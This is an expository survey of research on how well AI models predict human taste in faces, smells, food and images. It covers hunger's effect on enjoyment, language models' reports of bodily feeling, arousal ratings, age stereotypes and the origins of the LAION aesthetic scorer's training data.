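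The ceiling was lower for the mixed set of faces that Grandas and colleagues used. The average of everyone else's ratings correlated with a typical person's ratings at 0.59, and the ratings from models other than Grok correlated with individual people's at 0.43 to 0.46. Better knowledge of shared taste would close some of that gap, but the models would have to learn about individuals to do much better than 0.59.

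Leder and colleagues asked the other half of the women to ignore their own taste and rate the pictures as other people would. This is closer to what an AI system does, so it is a fairer comparison for the models than people's own opinions. The private share for faces fell from 36% to 27%, and the two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98, so the women knew the common standard well. But the variance figures imply that an individual woman's agreement with the average opinion would rise only slightly, from about 0.71 to 0.74. The people in the larger study would probably still have done worse than GPT, Claude and Gemini if they had been trying to predict the average.

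The women also gave faces higher scores when predicting other people's taste (a mean of 3.79) than when reporting their own (2.97). Leder and colleagues suggest that the women thought they were more critical than most people. The models' scores could be high for a similar reason if the writing they learned from overstates how much people in general like faces, though this would explain only part of their error.

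### Where private taste comes from

Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues (2015) studied twins to find out why people differ in which faces they find attractive. They first tested more than 35,000 volunteers through a website, then had 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of same-sex non-identical twins rate 200 faces, according to Wellesley College's *New Study Shows Opinions About Beauty Are Shaped By Past Experiences*. Medical News Today reports that agreement between two people chosen at random was about 48% and disagreement about 52%, after the researchers allowed for inconsistency in each person's own ratings.

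Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while non-identical twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If genes cause people's tastes to differ, identical twins should be more alike. A simple estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences, is

heritability ≈ 2 × (correlation in identical pairs − correlation in non-identical pairs)

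For example, correlations of 0.30 and 0.19 would give 22%, the figure that *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) reports for the 2015 study. Germine and her colleagues concluded that differences in taste come mostly from experiences particular to each person, not from genes or from growing up in the same family.

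Bignardi and colleagues reanalysed the ratings and found a problem with this interpretation. The original measure was close to what they call taste-typicality, which is how well a person's ratings match the group's average. Twins with fairly unusual taste could get the same score while liking completely different faces. So they also compared the twins' ratings directly. Averaged over faces, landscapes and other scenes, and abstract images, the ratings correlated at 0.64 in identical pairs, 0.60 in non-identical pairs and 0.54 in pairs of unrelated people. For faces alone, the difference between identical and non-identical twins was not statistically significant, although it was in a second group of twins.

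Genes therefore seem to have only a small effect on which faces someone prefers, which supports the original conclusion even though the original measure was unsuitable for testing it. A system could learn little more about a woman's private taste from her relatives' ratings than from a stranger's. It would need records of her own choices, or of the experiences that shaped them.

The twin results are compatible with an evolutionary explanation of shared taste. Heritability concerns only the differences between people, so if evolution had given everyone the same liking for youthful faces, genes would explain none of the differences in that liking. We also can't tell from these studies whether desire contributes to private taste. The personal experiences that shape it could include falling in love with someone who has a crooked nose or having a kind teacher with one. Leder and colleagues speculate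 that people looking for a partner may have more individual preferences, but they did not test this.

### Predicting one person's choices

Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, trained an aesthetic scorer to predict individual people's ratings. They collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 AI-generated images, with around 15 people rating each image. The images included art, fashion, buildings, food and some portraits, but the study was not about facial attractiveness.

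The scorer combines information about the picture with the user's age, gender and other background details. It also learns a list of numbers for each user in the training data, which can capture preferences that those details don't explain. A new user has no such list, so the system starts with 15 images that she has rated and calculates a profile:

profile = sum of (rating × image vector) / sum of ratings

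The image vectors come from a vision model. Images the user rated highly count for more in her profile, so it lies closer to the kind of picture she likes. The system finds the five known users with the most similar profiles and combines what it has learned about them. The method assumes that people who liked similar pictures before will agree about new ones.

The researchers tested the scorer on pairs of images about which users disagreed. Suppose Ann prefers a misty forest to a bright kitchen and Ben prefers the kitchen. A scorer that ignores who is looking gets one of them right and the other wrong, so it scores 50% on such pairs. The personalised scorer predicted 61% of these preferences correctly for users in its training data and 55% for new users. It had evidently learned something about individual taste, but for new users it did only slightly better than chance.

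Across all pairs of images, the scorer predicted new users' preferences correctly 66% of the time, compared with 64% for HPSv3, a reward model that gives everyone the same scores. When Maerten and colleagues left out pairs that a user had rated almost equally, the scorer's accuracy rose to nearly 80%. Some of its errors were therefore on pairs where the user had little preference and might have ranked the images the other way on another day.

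The researchers also used the scorer to improve images for six known users by having a language model rewrite an image generator's prompts. In blind comparisons, images made for the user doing the judging scored 1065, images made for the other users 1038 and the original images 1016. If these scores follow the usual Elo scale, used in chess, people would choose an image made for them over one made for someone else about 54% of the time, and over the original about 57% of the time. Nearly half of the improvement came from changes that people liked even in images made for someone else.

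Maerten and colleagues gave the scorer each user's background details but no information about sexual preference or bodily state. They also removed sexual images before collecting ratings, so much of the influence of desire was probably missing from the private taste they tested it on. Developers of a scorer for faces could ask users which sex they are attracted to, but this might help more with predicting whose pictures users will seek out than with predicting their ratings. Tracking changes in desire from one evening to the next would be harder, because the profile treats all of a user's past ratings as evidence of a single, stable taste.

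## Smell, food and the effect of appetite

Hunger can change what a person enjoys during a single meal, and the AI systems that predict people's taste in food cannot feel hungry or taste anything. A model that rates smells or foods usually has to work from a substitute, such as a molecule's structure, a list of ingredients or a name, whereas a network that rates faces receives the photographs that people saw.

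### Predicting smell from a molecule

*Predicting human olfactory perception from chemical features of odor molecules* (Keller, Gerkin and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of a competition, the DREAM Olfaction Prediction Challenge. Forty-nine people smelled 476 molecules and rated how strong and how pleasant each one was, and how well 19 words such as "garlic" and "flower" described it. Twenty-two teams received 4,884 chemical measurements of each molecule and trained models on most of the ratings. The organisers kept back the ratings of 69 molecules for the final test.

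The best predictions of pleasantness correlated at 0.71 with people's average ratings and at 0.41 with individuals' ratings. Part of the drop comes from people's inconsistency. Each person rated 20 of the molecules twice, and a leading model predicted individual ratings nearly as well as people's second ratings matched their first. The difference was statistically significant only on the "burnt" scale.

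In *A Principal Odor Map Unifies Diverse Tasks in Olfactory Perception*, Lee, Mayhew and colleagues (2023) trained a graph neural network to describe a molecule's smell from its atoms and the bonds between them. They trained it on about 5,000 molecules that perfume and flavour databases describe with words such as "creamy" and "grassy". A trained panel of at least 15 people then smelled 400 new molecules and rated each one on 55 such words. The researchers dropped 77 molecules, mostly because the samples smelled too weak or contained impurities. For 53% of the remaining 323, the network's description was closer to the panel's average than the median panellist's was. An older type of model did so for 41%.

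The network also did better than the older model when chemical structure was misleading. The researchers found 41 sets of three molecules in which the two with similar structures smell less alike than a pair with different structures. The network got half of these right, and the older model got 19%. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports 64.3% for a newer, general model of chemistry, though not necessarily on the same molecules.

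Lee and colleagues predicted what molecules smell like, not whether people enjoy them. General knowledge of chemistry seems to be a poor guide to people's reactions, according to Huang and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Predictive Accuracy*. They tested whether molecules that were close together in the representations of two models, trained on molecules but not on smell, also received similar ratings for strength, pleasantness and familiarity. In two datasets, the correlations were between 0.02 and 0.13, while the same measure gave 0.74 and 0.86 when the researchers compared two groups of human raters. Adding one of the models to ordinary chemical measurements did not clearly improve predictions either. As with the photographs, a system apparently needs ratings from people to learn which features matter to them.

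### Language models on smell and food

Language models can use what people have written about smells. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models and settings, partly on ratings from the DREAM data. In one task, the models had to choose which of two molecules people find more pleasant. They were right for 70% to 75% of the 175 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The pairs were fairly easy because one molecule always scored above the median and the other below it, at least 10 points apart on a 100-point scale. When the models rated pleasantness directly, the best correlation with people's average ratings was about 0.60.

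Models that were stronger overall had little advantage in choosing the more pleasant molecule. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score across all eight kinds of question and Llama 3.3 the worst, but on this task they were right 74% and 72% of the time, respectively. Across the whole test, models did about 7 percentage points better when the question gave a molecule's common name instead of a code for its structure. Makri and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on associations with words. On this account, a model can often pick the more pleasant molecule by using what people have written about smells, without being able to smell.

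Predicting the flavour of whole foods is harder, partly because tasters disagree so much. *TasteBench* (Thomas, Patnaik and colleagues, 2026) used more than 21,000 evaluations of 215 plant-based foods, such as meat and cheese substitutes. The models received ingredients, nutrition facts and photographs, and had to predict which of two products people had found more similar to the animal version. The best model agreed with the panel's average on 66.1% of pairs, compared with 65.0% for the median taster. *TasteBench* estimates the highest achievable score at 82.5%, based on how well two halves of the panel agreed.

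Matching the median taster is therefore a modest achievement here. The test also measured resemblance, which influences liking, but someone may enjoy oat milk that tastes nothing like cow's milk. Three models classified single molecules as sweet, bitter and so on with accuracies from 84% to 90%, but using a more accurate model didn't clearly improve predictions about food.

Some general vision-language models rate food higher than people do, as they do with faces. In *FoodSense* (2026), people's ratings of taste from photographs of food averaged 3.88, while the models InternVL and LLaVA averaged 4.49 and 4.47. InternVL gave nearly every food the same score, with a standard deviation of 0.08 compared with 0.50 for people. Another general model, Gemma, came close to the human average without special training, though its scores also varied too little. A model that the researchers trained on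 people's ratings matched both the average and the spread.

### How far people agree about smells

Most of these systems learn from a few populations, so they would be of little use elsewhere if cultures disagreed about which smells are pleasant. In *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*, Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues (2022) asked 225 people from nine cultures, including hunter-gatherers, farmers and city dwellers, to rank ten odours from most to least pleasant. The identity of the molecule explained 41% of the variation in rank and culture explained 6%. The other 54% (the figures are rounded) came from differences between individuals, including any inconsistency in how they ranked the odours.

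The researchers also trained a model on New Yorkers' ratings of 466 other molecules. In every culture, its predictions matched the group's average ranking better than a randomly chosen member's ranking did. A system can evidently use molecular structure alone to learn much of the shared ranking from people on another continent.

But the study's design made agreement easier to find. Arshamian and colleagues chose odours that covered the whole range of New Yorkers' ratings, and a wide range increases the share of variation that the molecule explains, as it does with faces. Rankings also can't show whether one group likes all the odours less than another does.

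In *Is the Perception of Odor Pleasantness Shared Across Cultures and Ecological Conditions?*, Sorokowski, Misiak and colleagues (2024) had 582 people from five populations rate 15 odours. Ratings can show whether one population likes odours more overall than another. The odour explained 14% of the variation in ratings and the population explained 7%. On a scale converted to 0–100, the Hadza of Tanzania gave an average rating of 29 and Poles gave 55. A model that also allowed each population its own preferences among the odours explained 28%, so those preferences account for roughly another 7%. For example, the Tsimane' liked the smell of leather and disliked coffee. This second 7% is the closest equivalent to Arshamian's 6% for culture, so the two studies conflict less than they first appear to.

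Familiarity predicted pleasantness better than either the odour or the population did. In the four populations that rated familiarity, it explained 37% of the variation in pleasantness. Exposure may teach people to like a smell, but people also seek out smells they already like, and the study can't separate the two effects.

*Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures* (Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues, October 2026) reported similar results from 394 people aged 3 to 81. People in the four cultures ranked 11 odours in much the same order but gave them different scores. They agreed more about pleasant smells than unpleasant ones, although the researchers had expected the opposite because disgust helps people avoid spoiled food. This is weak evidence against a role for disgust, because the three least popular odours were fish, garlic and butter, which many people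 enjoy eating.

Arshamian and colleagues point out that agreement between cultures doesn't show that preferences are innate, because people everywhere may share some of the experiences that shape them. Such agreement also doesn't show that a person's preferences stay the same from one hour to the next.

### The same sweetness before and after sugar

In 1971, the physiologist Michel Cabanac and his colleagues asked people to rate how pleasant a sweet solution was. After swallowing glucose syrup, the participants found the same solution less pleasant. Cabanac called this kind of change alliesthesia. *Sensory pleasure*, one of his later papers, explains in its abstract that a stimulus can be pleasant or unpleasant depending on the state of the body. Temperature is the simplest example, since warm things feel good when a person is too cold, and cold things when a person is too hot.

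People in these experiments also rated how strong the tastes were, and those ratings did not change between hunger and fullness, according to Bedard (1989), who reviewed Cabanac's work in a master's thesis. When people were full, the solution apparently tasted just as sweet, but they enjoyed it less. A model could therefore predict perfectly how sweet people find a drink and still be wrong about whether they like it.

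Cabanac and his colleagues changed people's hunger while keeping the stimulus the same, which none of the studies of beauty described above did. Their results are therefore good evidence that enjoyment of a taste depends causally on a drive, though they don't show the same for beauty.

### Reward as the reduction of a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a formula for this dependence. They describe the body by a list of quantities it has to regulate, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with an ideal level called its set point. The drive measures how far the body is from its set points:

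drive = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first quantity and h₁* is its set point. The numbers n and m control how quickly the drive grows as the body moves away from its set points. The reward from eating something is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

reward = drive before eating − drive after eating

When there is only one need, setting n to 4 and m to 2 makes the drive the square of the distance from the set point. The table gives the reward for people who start at different levels, assuming a set point of 10 and a portion of food that raises the level by 4.

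| Level before | Level after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 36 | 4 | 32 |
| 6 | 10 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 8 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 13 | 1 | 9 | −8 |

The food is the same in every row, but it is very rewarding to someone at level 4, worth nothing to someone at level 8, and punishing to someone at level 9. It is worth nothing at level 8 because eating it takes her as far above the set point as she was below it.

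In this formula, one need can also change the reward for meeting another. If the person at level 4 is equally far from her set point for water, the drive is √(6⁴ + 6⁴), or about 50.9, before she eats and √(2⁴ + 6⁴), or about 36.2, afterwards. The reward for eating falls from 32 to about 15 even though her need for food hasn't changed, so a record of hunger alone wouldn't show the effect.

Reward in this sense differs slightly from pleasure. People enjoy a sweet taste before the sugar has reached their blood, so the change in blood sugar can't cause that pleasure. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses sensations from the mouth to estimate how much good the food will do. They also use this idea to explain overeating. If very tasty food leads the brain to overestimate the benefit, people may keep eating after they have had enough.

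*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to the brain's dopamine response to salty tastes, which depends on whether the body needs sodium. This is some evidence for the theory, but dopamine has more to do with wanting than with liking, so it supports the formula more as an account of motivation than of enjoyment.

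### What average ratings hide

Suppose people rate two dishes from 1 to 10, and half of them are hungry while the other half have just eaten.

| Dish | Rating when hungry | Rating when sated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5.5 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

A model trained on the averages predicts 5.5 for both dishes, so it cannot rank them. Yet hungry people rate A 2 points higher than B, and sated people do the reverse. If a canteen served everyone A, the average rating would be 5.5, compared with 6.5 if it served A to hungry people and B to sated people.

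The model's recommendation would also depend on when the researchers collected the ratings. If they collected them just before lunch and 80% of the raters were hungry, A would average 7.0 and B 5.8. The model would then recommend A to everyone, including people who had just eaten.

More raters wouldn't solve the problem, because they would only make the averages more precise. The usual checks wouldn't reveal it either. If researchers split many raters at random, both halves contain about the same proportion of hungry people, so their average ratings agree and look reliable. When the same person rates something twice, as in the DREAM data, any change caused by hunger counts as inconsistency. A model can therefore come close to the supposed limit of accuracy without using any information about appetite. Some of the 54% of variation that Arshamian and colleagues attribute to individuals may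 also reflect how people felt that day rather than lasting differences in taste.

Researchers sometimes ask language models directly for average preferences. *What can large language models do for sustainable food?* (2025) uses one prompt to have a model rate recipes by "standard American omnivore taste preferences" and another to have it judge which of two products a group of 100 omnivores would rank higher. Neither prompt includes when these people last ate. Language models are trained on plenty of text about hunger, and a model might well change its answer if told the omnivores had just eaten a large dinner, but these prompts don't test that.

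### Recording the rater's hunger

In the example of the two dishes, recording whether each rater was hungry would solve the problem, as long as the model let hunger affect each dish differently. If it instead learned a single hunger adjustment for all food, it would predict the average rating for both dishes, which is 7 among hungry people and 4 among sated people. It would have learned that hungry people enjoy food more, but it still couldn't choose between A and B. Learning the difference requires ratings of each dish, or of similar dishes, from people in both states.

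The experiments with sweet solutions are good evidence that such records would contain useful information, but they don't show how much a record of hunger would improve predictions for a varied set of foods. None of the smell and food models described above takes the rater's bodily state as an input, so their results don't show this either. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* does include internal states, but in simulated eaters, whose energy levels are known exactly. Researchers have to estimate a real person's energy level.

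The time since someone's last meal is easy to record but gives only a rough estimate of their appetite. Sweetness usually becomes less pleasant after people consume glucose, but Cabanac and his colleagues found that long-term dieting prevented this change. Two people who had just eaten the same lunch could therefore react differently to dessert. People also tire of the food they have been eating while still enjoying others, so what they ate matters as well as when. A questionnaire could cover diet, the last meal and thirst, though people may not report these accurately.

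Records of what people choose may also fail to show how appetite affects their taste. *Ingestive Classics*, a series from SSIB, a society of researchers who study eating and drinking, summarises a 1957 review by the psychologist P. T. Young. He argued that the body's state affects how good food tastes, but also showed that a changed preference may not affect choices that have become habitual. Someone who orders the same curry every Friday may order it even when she isn't hungry and would enjoy soup more. A model trained on her orders would treat her taste as unaffected by hunger, even if the data accurately recorded how hungry she was each time.

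Researchers could measure how much hunger data helps a model by having the same people rate the same foods before and after lunch. They would then compare two models, one told how hungry the raters were and one not, on foods neither had seen. They could repeat the test with photographs, asking how beautiful the food looks. Cabanac's results make it likely that hunger data would improve predictions of how much people enjoy eating the food, but they leave open whether it would improve predictions of how beautiful people find the food in photographs.

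## What language models say a picture does to the body

Abe and colleagues, whose models gave higher beauty ratings than people did, asked chatbots that accept images how beautiful a picture is, what feelings it causes and where in the body people notice them. Their human data came from an experiment that Washizu, Abe and colleagues describe in *Bodily sensations, emotions, and personality traits in the aesthetic experience* (2025). In Japan, 511 people each looked at 18 everyday photographs from a set of 347, so each photograph had about 26 raters on average. For each photograph, they clicked on an outline of a body wherever they felt a reaction, clicking more often for stronger sensations. They then rated valence, arousal and beauty from 1 to 9, and chose from a list of 32 emotions the three they felt most strongly.

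Abe and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash similar questions. All three models now have much stronger successors. The models gave a number to each of seven named body parts (the head, the upper abdomen, the lower abdomen, both hands and both feet) instead of clicking on an outline.

### Agreement about beauty, disagreement about the body

For each 1-point rise in people's average beauty rating between photographs, the models' average rose by about 0.97 points. A photograph's content influenced both people's and models' ratings more than its composition, light or colour did. For both, higher beauty ratings were associated with joy and satisfaction, and lower ratings with disgust and disappointment.

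The models' bodily reports agreed much less with people's. For each photograph, the researchers converted people's clicks and the models' numbers into shares of the total, then checked how each body part's share varied with beauty across the 347 photographs. Among people, only the share for the upper abdomen clearly rose with beauty. Most of the models showed no such link, and their shares for the hands and feet fell as beauty rose. People's arousal ratings rose with sensation in the lower abdomen, while the models' arousal ratings were related to sensation in several parts across the body.

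The result for hands and feet may partly reflect the use of each body part's share of total sensation instead of its raw rating. Suppose a model's ratings for a dull photograph are 2 for the head and 1 for each hand and foot, so that the hands and feet make up 67% of the total. If a beautiful photograph raises only the head rating, to 4, the share for the hands and feet falls to 50%. This wouldn't explain the lack of a link with the upper abdomen.

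Despite this mismatch, whatever its cause, the models closely followed people's average beauty ratings. Their success at predicting beauty is therefore poor evidence that they have learned what people feel in their bodies when they see something beautiful.

### Craving, awe and rarely chosen emotions

People tended to find photographs they associated with craving less pleasant, but not clearly more or less beautiful. Washizu and colleagues suggest that craving is unpleasant because the person lacks what she wants, however appealing it looks. This gives some support to Kant's separation of beauty from appetite. The models linked craving with beauty more closely than people did, and Abe and colleagues suspect that the models fail to distinguish bodily desire from appreciation.

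Another possible reason is that people and models answered in different formats. People could name only three emotions, which scored 3, 2 and 1 points, whereas the models rated all 32 from 1 to 9. If someone admiring a photograph of a cake felt joy, satisfaction, interest and a little craving, from strongest to weakest, her craving would score zero. A model that put the four emotions in the same order could still give craving a 5.

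Models can tell which pictures make people crave food. *Visual Affect Analysis* used 480 AI-generated pictures, including 40 for which craving was the emotion people rated highest. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash identified all 40 and labeled no other picture as craving. Knowing how craving relates to beauty is a separate task, and the evidence that models get it wrong is weaker.

The models also linked awe with beauty, as many writers on aesthetics do. People in the Japanese study tended to link awe with unpleasantness, perhaps because it can include fear. Both people and models answered in Japanese, but if the models relied on what they had learned from English, a difference between the English and Japanese words for awe might also have contributed to the mismatch.

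Some emotions, such as guilt, sexual desire and triumph, hardly ever appeared among the models' top three. Abe and colleagues counted how many photographs never received each emotion, and found that the models' choices were more concentrated than people's. However, they asked each model at most five times per photograph, so an emotion could be missing from more photographs even if a model was as likely as a person to choose it. If every rater had a 2% chance of choosing sexual desire, none of 26 people would choose it for about 205 of the 347 photographs, and five runs of a model would miss it for about 314. Making the models' answers more random mostly produced more of the common emotions, which suggests that the difference isn't only due to sample size.

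### Why arousal is harder than valence

*Visual Affect Analysis* tested 16 models on naming the main emotion a picture causes, and seven of them on rating its valence and arousal. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including several from the second half of 2026, on the same 900 photographs that Conwell and colleagues used. The table gives correlations with people's average ratings. The last row is for object-recognition networks, whose activity Conwell and colleagues converted into ratings with a fitted formula.

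| Pictures | Source of the ratings | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 AI-generated pictures | Seven models, average | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| 692 photographs (IAPS) | Seven models, average | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| 504 photographs (NAPS) | Seven models, average | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| 900 photographs (OASIS) | 17 models, median | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 900 photographs (OASIS) | 72 vision networks with a fitted formula, average | 0.66 | 0.69 |

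The newest models are still much worse at predicting arousal than valence. Claude Opus 5 reached 0.92 for valence and 0.71 for arousal, and GPT-5.6 Luna Pro reached 0.89 and 0.68. Newer versions were not consistently better. GPT-5.2 reached 0.70 for arousal, slightly above GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did as well as Opus 5. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, the newest model to give ratings, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.74 on one set of photographs but only 0.39 on the AI-generated pictures, below the average of the seven models.

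Disagreement between people explains only part of the gap. For the AI-generated pictures, the average arousal ratings from two halves of the raters correlated at only 0.69, so these averages are fairly noisy, but either half still predicted the other much better than any model predicted the average. For the 900 photographs, Conwell and colleagues put the reliability of average arousal ratings at 0.96, so a model could score far above 0.67.

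Some of the disagreement between models and people may come from the word "aroused" itself. People rated how calm and how aroused each of the AI-generated pictures made them feel, on separate scales. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.84 for calm but 0.44 for aroused, although psychologists usually treat the two as opposite ends of one scale. People also agreed with each other far more about which pictures were calming than about which were arousing. *Visual Affect Analysis* notes that "arousal" can mean bodily activation, alertness, energy or how much something stands out, so people and models may be rating slightly different things.

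This helps to explain why researchers can predict arousal so well from vision networks when language models report it poorly. On the same 900 photographs, though, the average vision network did only about as well on arousal as the language models, which did much better on valence. But some fitted formulas, such as the one Yonekura and colleagues used for photographs of rooms and buildings, do much better on arousal than these language models. A fitted formula learns from a particular group's ratings, so it can match how that group used the arousal scale, however they understood the word. A language model has only the question and its general knowledge, which may be enough for a familiar idea like pleasantness but not for arousal.

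Studies of models' internal activity also find valence more consistently than arousal. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extracted a pattern of activity for each of six emotions from three models, using stories, photographs of faces and generated images. The main difference among the six patterns matched human valence fairly consistently, while the second matched arousal well for some sources and poorly for others. With only six emotions, these correlations are very uncertain, and a model might represent arousal in a way this method misses.

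### What happens when the model knows who is looking

Arousal might be hard to predict because it depends on the viewer. *Visual Affect Analysis* tested whether describing the viewer helped two models, Gemma 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, predict ratings of the AI-generated pictures. Telling them a rater's age, gender and country often made their predictions slightly worse. Adding how strongly the rater had felt the emotion in question before seeing the picture improved both models' arousal predictions, though Gemini's only slightly.

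This is the closest these studies come to giving a model the rater's current state. But the improvement may not reflect a real effect of that state. Someone who tends to choose high numbers will probably report high arousal both before and after seeing a picture, so her first answer would help predict the second even if her state had no influence on her reaction.

Ridoy and colleagues tested age more thoroughly. They told models to imagine being 18 to 29, 30 to 59, or 60 or older, and compared the resulting changes in the models' ratings with the differences between real raters of different ages. The two were almost unrelated. After the researchers controlled for how pleasant each picture was overall, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to 0.09. The highest correlation possible, given the noise in the human data, was about 0.6.

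The largest error involved sexual desire. Fifty-four of the pleasant photographs had a warning for sensitive content, mostly nudity or erotic scenes. On a scale from 1 to 7, the models rated these pictures an average of 0.85 points less pleasant when told to answer as an older person than when told to answer as a young one. Real older people rated them 0.44 points more pleasant than young people did. All 17 models got the direction of the difference wrong, though its size among humans is uncertain because only 25 people aged 60 or over had rated pleasantness.

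The models' predictions seem to reflect a stereotype of old age. Prompts that described the viewer as retired, without mentioning age, produced a similar pattern. Without any instruction about age, the models predicted average valence as accurately for the sensitive pictures as for the others. They had evidently learned how much people in general enjoy erotic pictures, but were wrong about how this changes with age.

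### Possible explanations for the bodily mismatch

Abe and colleagues think that people's writing may contain too little about bodily feeling. Two people can look at the same apple and agree to call it red, but neither can feel a flutter in the other's stomach. People also differ in how well they notice such sensations and put them into words. A model trained on their writing might therefore learn a good deal about the outside world but much less about the inside of the body.

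*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) offers limited support for this explanation. It looked for emotion patterns in two open models using stories the models had written. The match with human arousal reached 0.45 with one model's stories but stayed below 0.21 with the other's, which suggests that some texts contain many more clues to arousal than others. But Xu and colleagues found that language models rate the arousal of words well, so the written record must contain enough to teach them what arousal is.

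The explanation is also doubtful for the upper abdomen. Washizu and colleagues describe the same region as the chest, "where the lungs and heart are located", and connect it with gasping at something beautiful or feeling one's heart beat faster. These reactions are among the most common ways of writing about beauty, so a language model has probably read enough to associate them with it.

The wording of the questions is a more likely cause. People clicked on an outline of the body and didn't have to name a body part, while the models chose from a list that included the upper abdomen but not the chest. If a model interpreted "upper abdomen" as the stomach, no option covered a racing heart. Abe and colleagues also asked the models which body parts they associated with each image, whereas people reported where they felt a reaction. A model might associate a photograph of someone tying a shoelace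 with hands and feet without implying that viewers feel anything there. If such photographs are less beautiful than landscapes, this alone would link hands and feet with lower beauty in the models' answers.

*Visual Affect Analysis* found that 13 changes to its prompt, such as telling the model to answer as a psychologist or a study participant, barely affected the results of two models, with the average correlation varying by no more than about 0.03. But for the AI-generated pictures this average covers 18 scales, so even a change of 0.3 in the correlation for arousal would have moved it by less than 0.02. None of the prompts asked about parts of the body. Ridoy and colleagues found that wording can matter for arousal. Every model they tested gave lower arousal ratings when told to imagine being older. They also asked six of the models about an older person in the third person, and only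 two of those gave lower ratings.

Training may also discourage models from describing bodily feelings. Abe and colleagues point out that Anthropic's published principles for earlier Claude models favoured answers that did not imply having a body or feelings. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models without chatbot training were somewhat closer to people, which also fits this explanation. But if training halved all of a model's numbers, each body part's share would stay the same, so a general reluctance to report sensation would not produce the mismatch. Training would have to lower the numbers for some body parts more than others, and nobody has shown that it does.

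People's reports are imperfect too. Washizu and colleagues found that people who said they were more aware of their bodies clicked more often, but did not find the photographs more beautiful. Earlier research on art had linked beauty with sensations in the head, not the chest. *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (2025) reports that a multimodal model captured how the brain organises emotions more accurately than people's self-reports did. But random noise usually weakens correlations, so it is a poor explanation for why a link appears in people's answers but not in the models'.

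But a shared habit of speech could create such a link. *A Tripartite Framework for Understanding the Embodied Mind* (2025), a review of studies that use body outlines, discusses whether people's answers reflect physical changes or come partly from metaphor and language. Someone who thinks of beauty as touching the heart might click on the chest even if her heart rate hasn't changed. If the answers do come partly from language, the pattern should be easier for models to learn from text, which makes it more likely that the questions were at fault.

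### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test whether the wording explains the mismatch by giving people and models the same questions. Half of the people would click on a body outline, and half would score a list of named parts that includes the chest. The researchers would give the models the same list and ask where most viewers would report feeling something. If people given the original list, which omits the chest, answered like the models, or if adding the chest made the models answer like people, the wording would explain much of the mismatch.

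Researchers could ask open models the same questions before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. If a model linked beauty to the chest before this training but not after, that would be strong evidence that the training had suppressed the link. If the link was missing both times, they could train one copy of the model on people's descriptions of what they felt in their bodies while looking at other pictures, and another copy on descriptions of the same pictures that left the body out. If only the first copy improved on new pictures, the link was likely missing because the model's original training data had too little writing about the body.

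The participants would also need to repeat the task a week later, to show how consistent their reports are, while the researchers recorded their heartbeat and breathing. If clicks on the chest increased with beauty but neither heartbeat nor breathing changed, the reports might mostly reflect how people talk about beauty. A model that reproduced them would then have learned that way of talking, and its answers would be weak evidence of what happens in a viewer's body.

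## Whose taste image reward models learn

Developers use aesthetic scorers and reward models to choose which pictures an image generator trains on and which of its pictures people see. These models are trained on ratings from fairly small groups, but their scores affect everyone who uses the generator. Raters who choose a more revealing picture, or avoid a frightening one, usually don't record why. A scorer trained on their choices may learn the effects of desire or fear without its developers intending it.

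### The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor

LAION is a non-profit that publishes free datasets for AI research, including one of nearly six billion captioned images from the web. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes a program built to pick out the good-looking images by predicting how much people would say they like each one on a scale from 1 to 10.

CLIP first converts the image into a list of numbers. The predictor then scores the image with a weighted sum of these numbers, like the one Conwell and colleagues fitted to ratings of photographs. Schuhmann also tried more complicated formulas, some of which predicted the ratings slightly better. He chose the weighted sum because he preferred the look of the images it ranked highest.

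*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced where the ratings came from. About 60% of the training images were photographs from an English-language photography contest website, where each averaged about 210 votes. Another 34% were AI-generated images rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, 50 of whom supplied 87% of those ratings. The remaining 6% were pictures of logos rated by 18 volunteers. Most images in the two smaller sets had only one rating.

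Members of the photography site rated each photograph as an entry in a contest with a particular theme, such as skyscapes. Photographs in contests with unpleasant themes, such as fear, tended to get lower scores. The predictor doesn't receive the theme, so it learned from these votes as if people had been rating pictures in general. A powerful photograph of something frightening could therefore count as a mediocre picture in training. Schuhmann also trained the predictor on average votes, which discards the site's data on how much voters disagreed. The photographs that divided voters most tended to be unconventional.

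The developers of Stable Diffusion, an influential image generator, trained its first version on about 600 million images that the predictor scored 5 or higher. Many companies no longer say what they train on, so it is hard to tell how much the predictor affects current generators. Researchers still often use the predictor to measure the quality of generated images.

### Three reward models trained on choices

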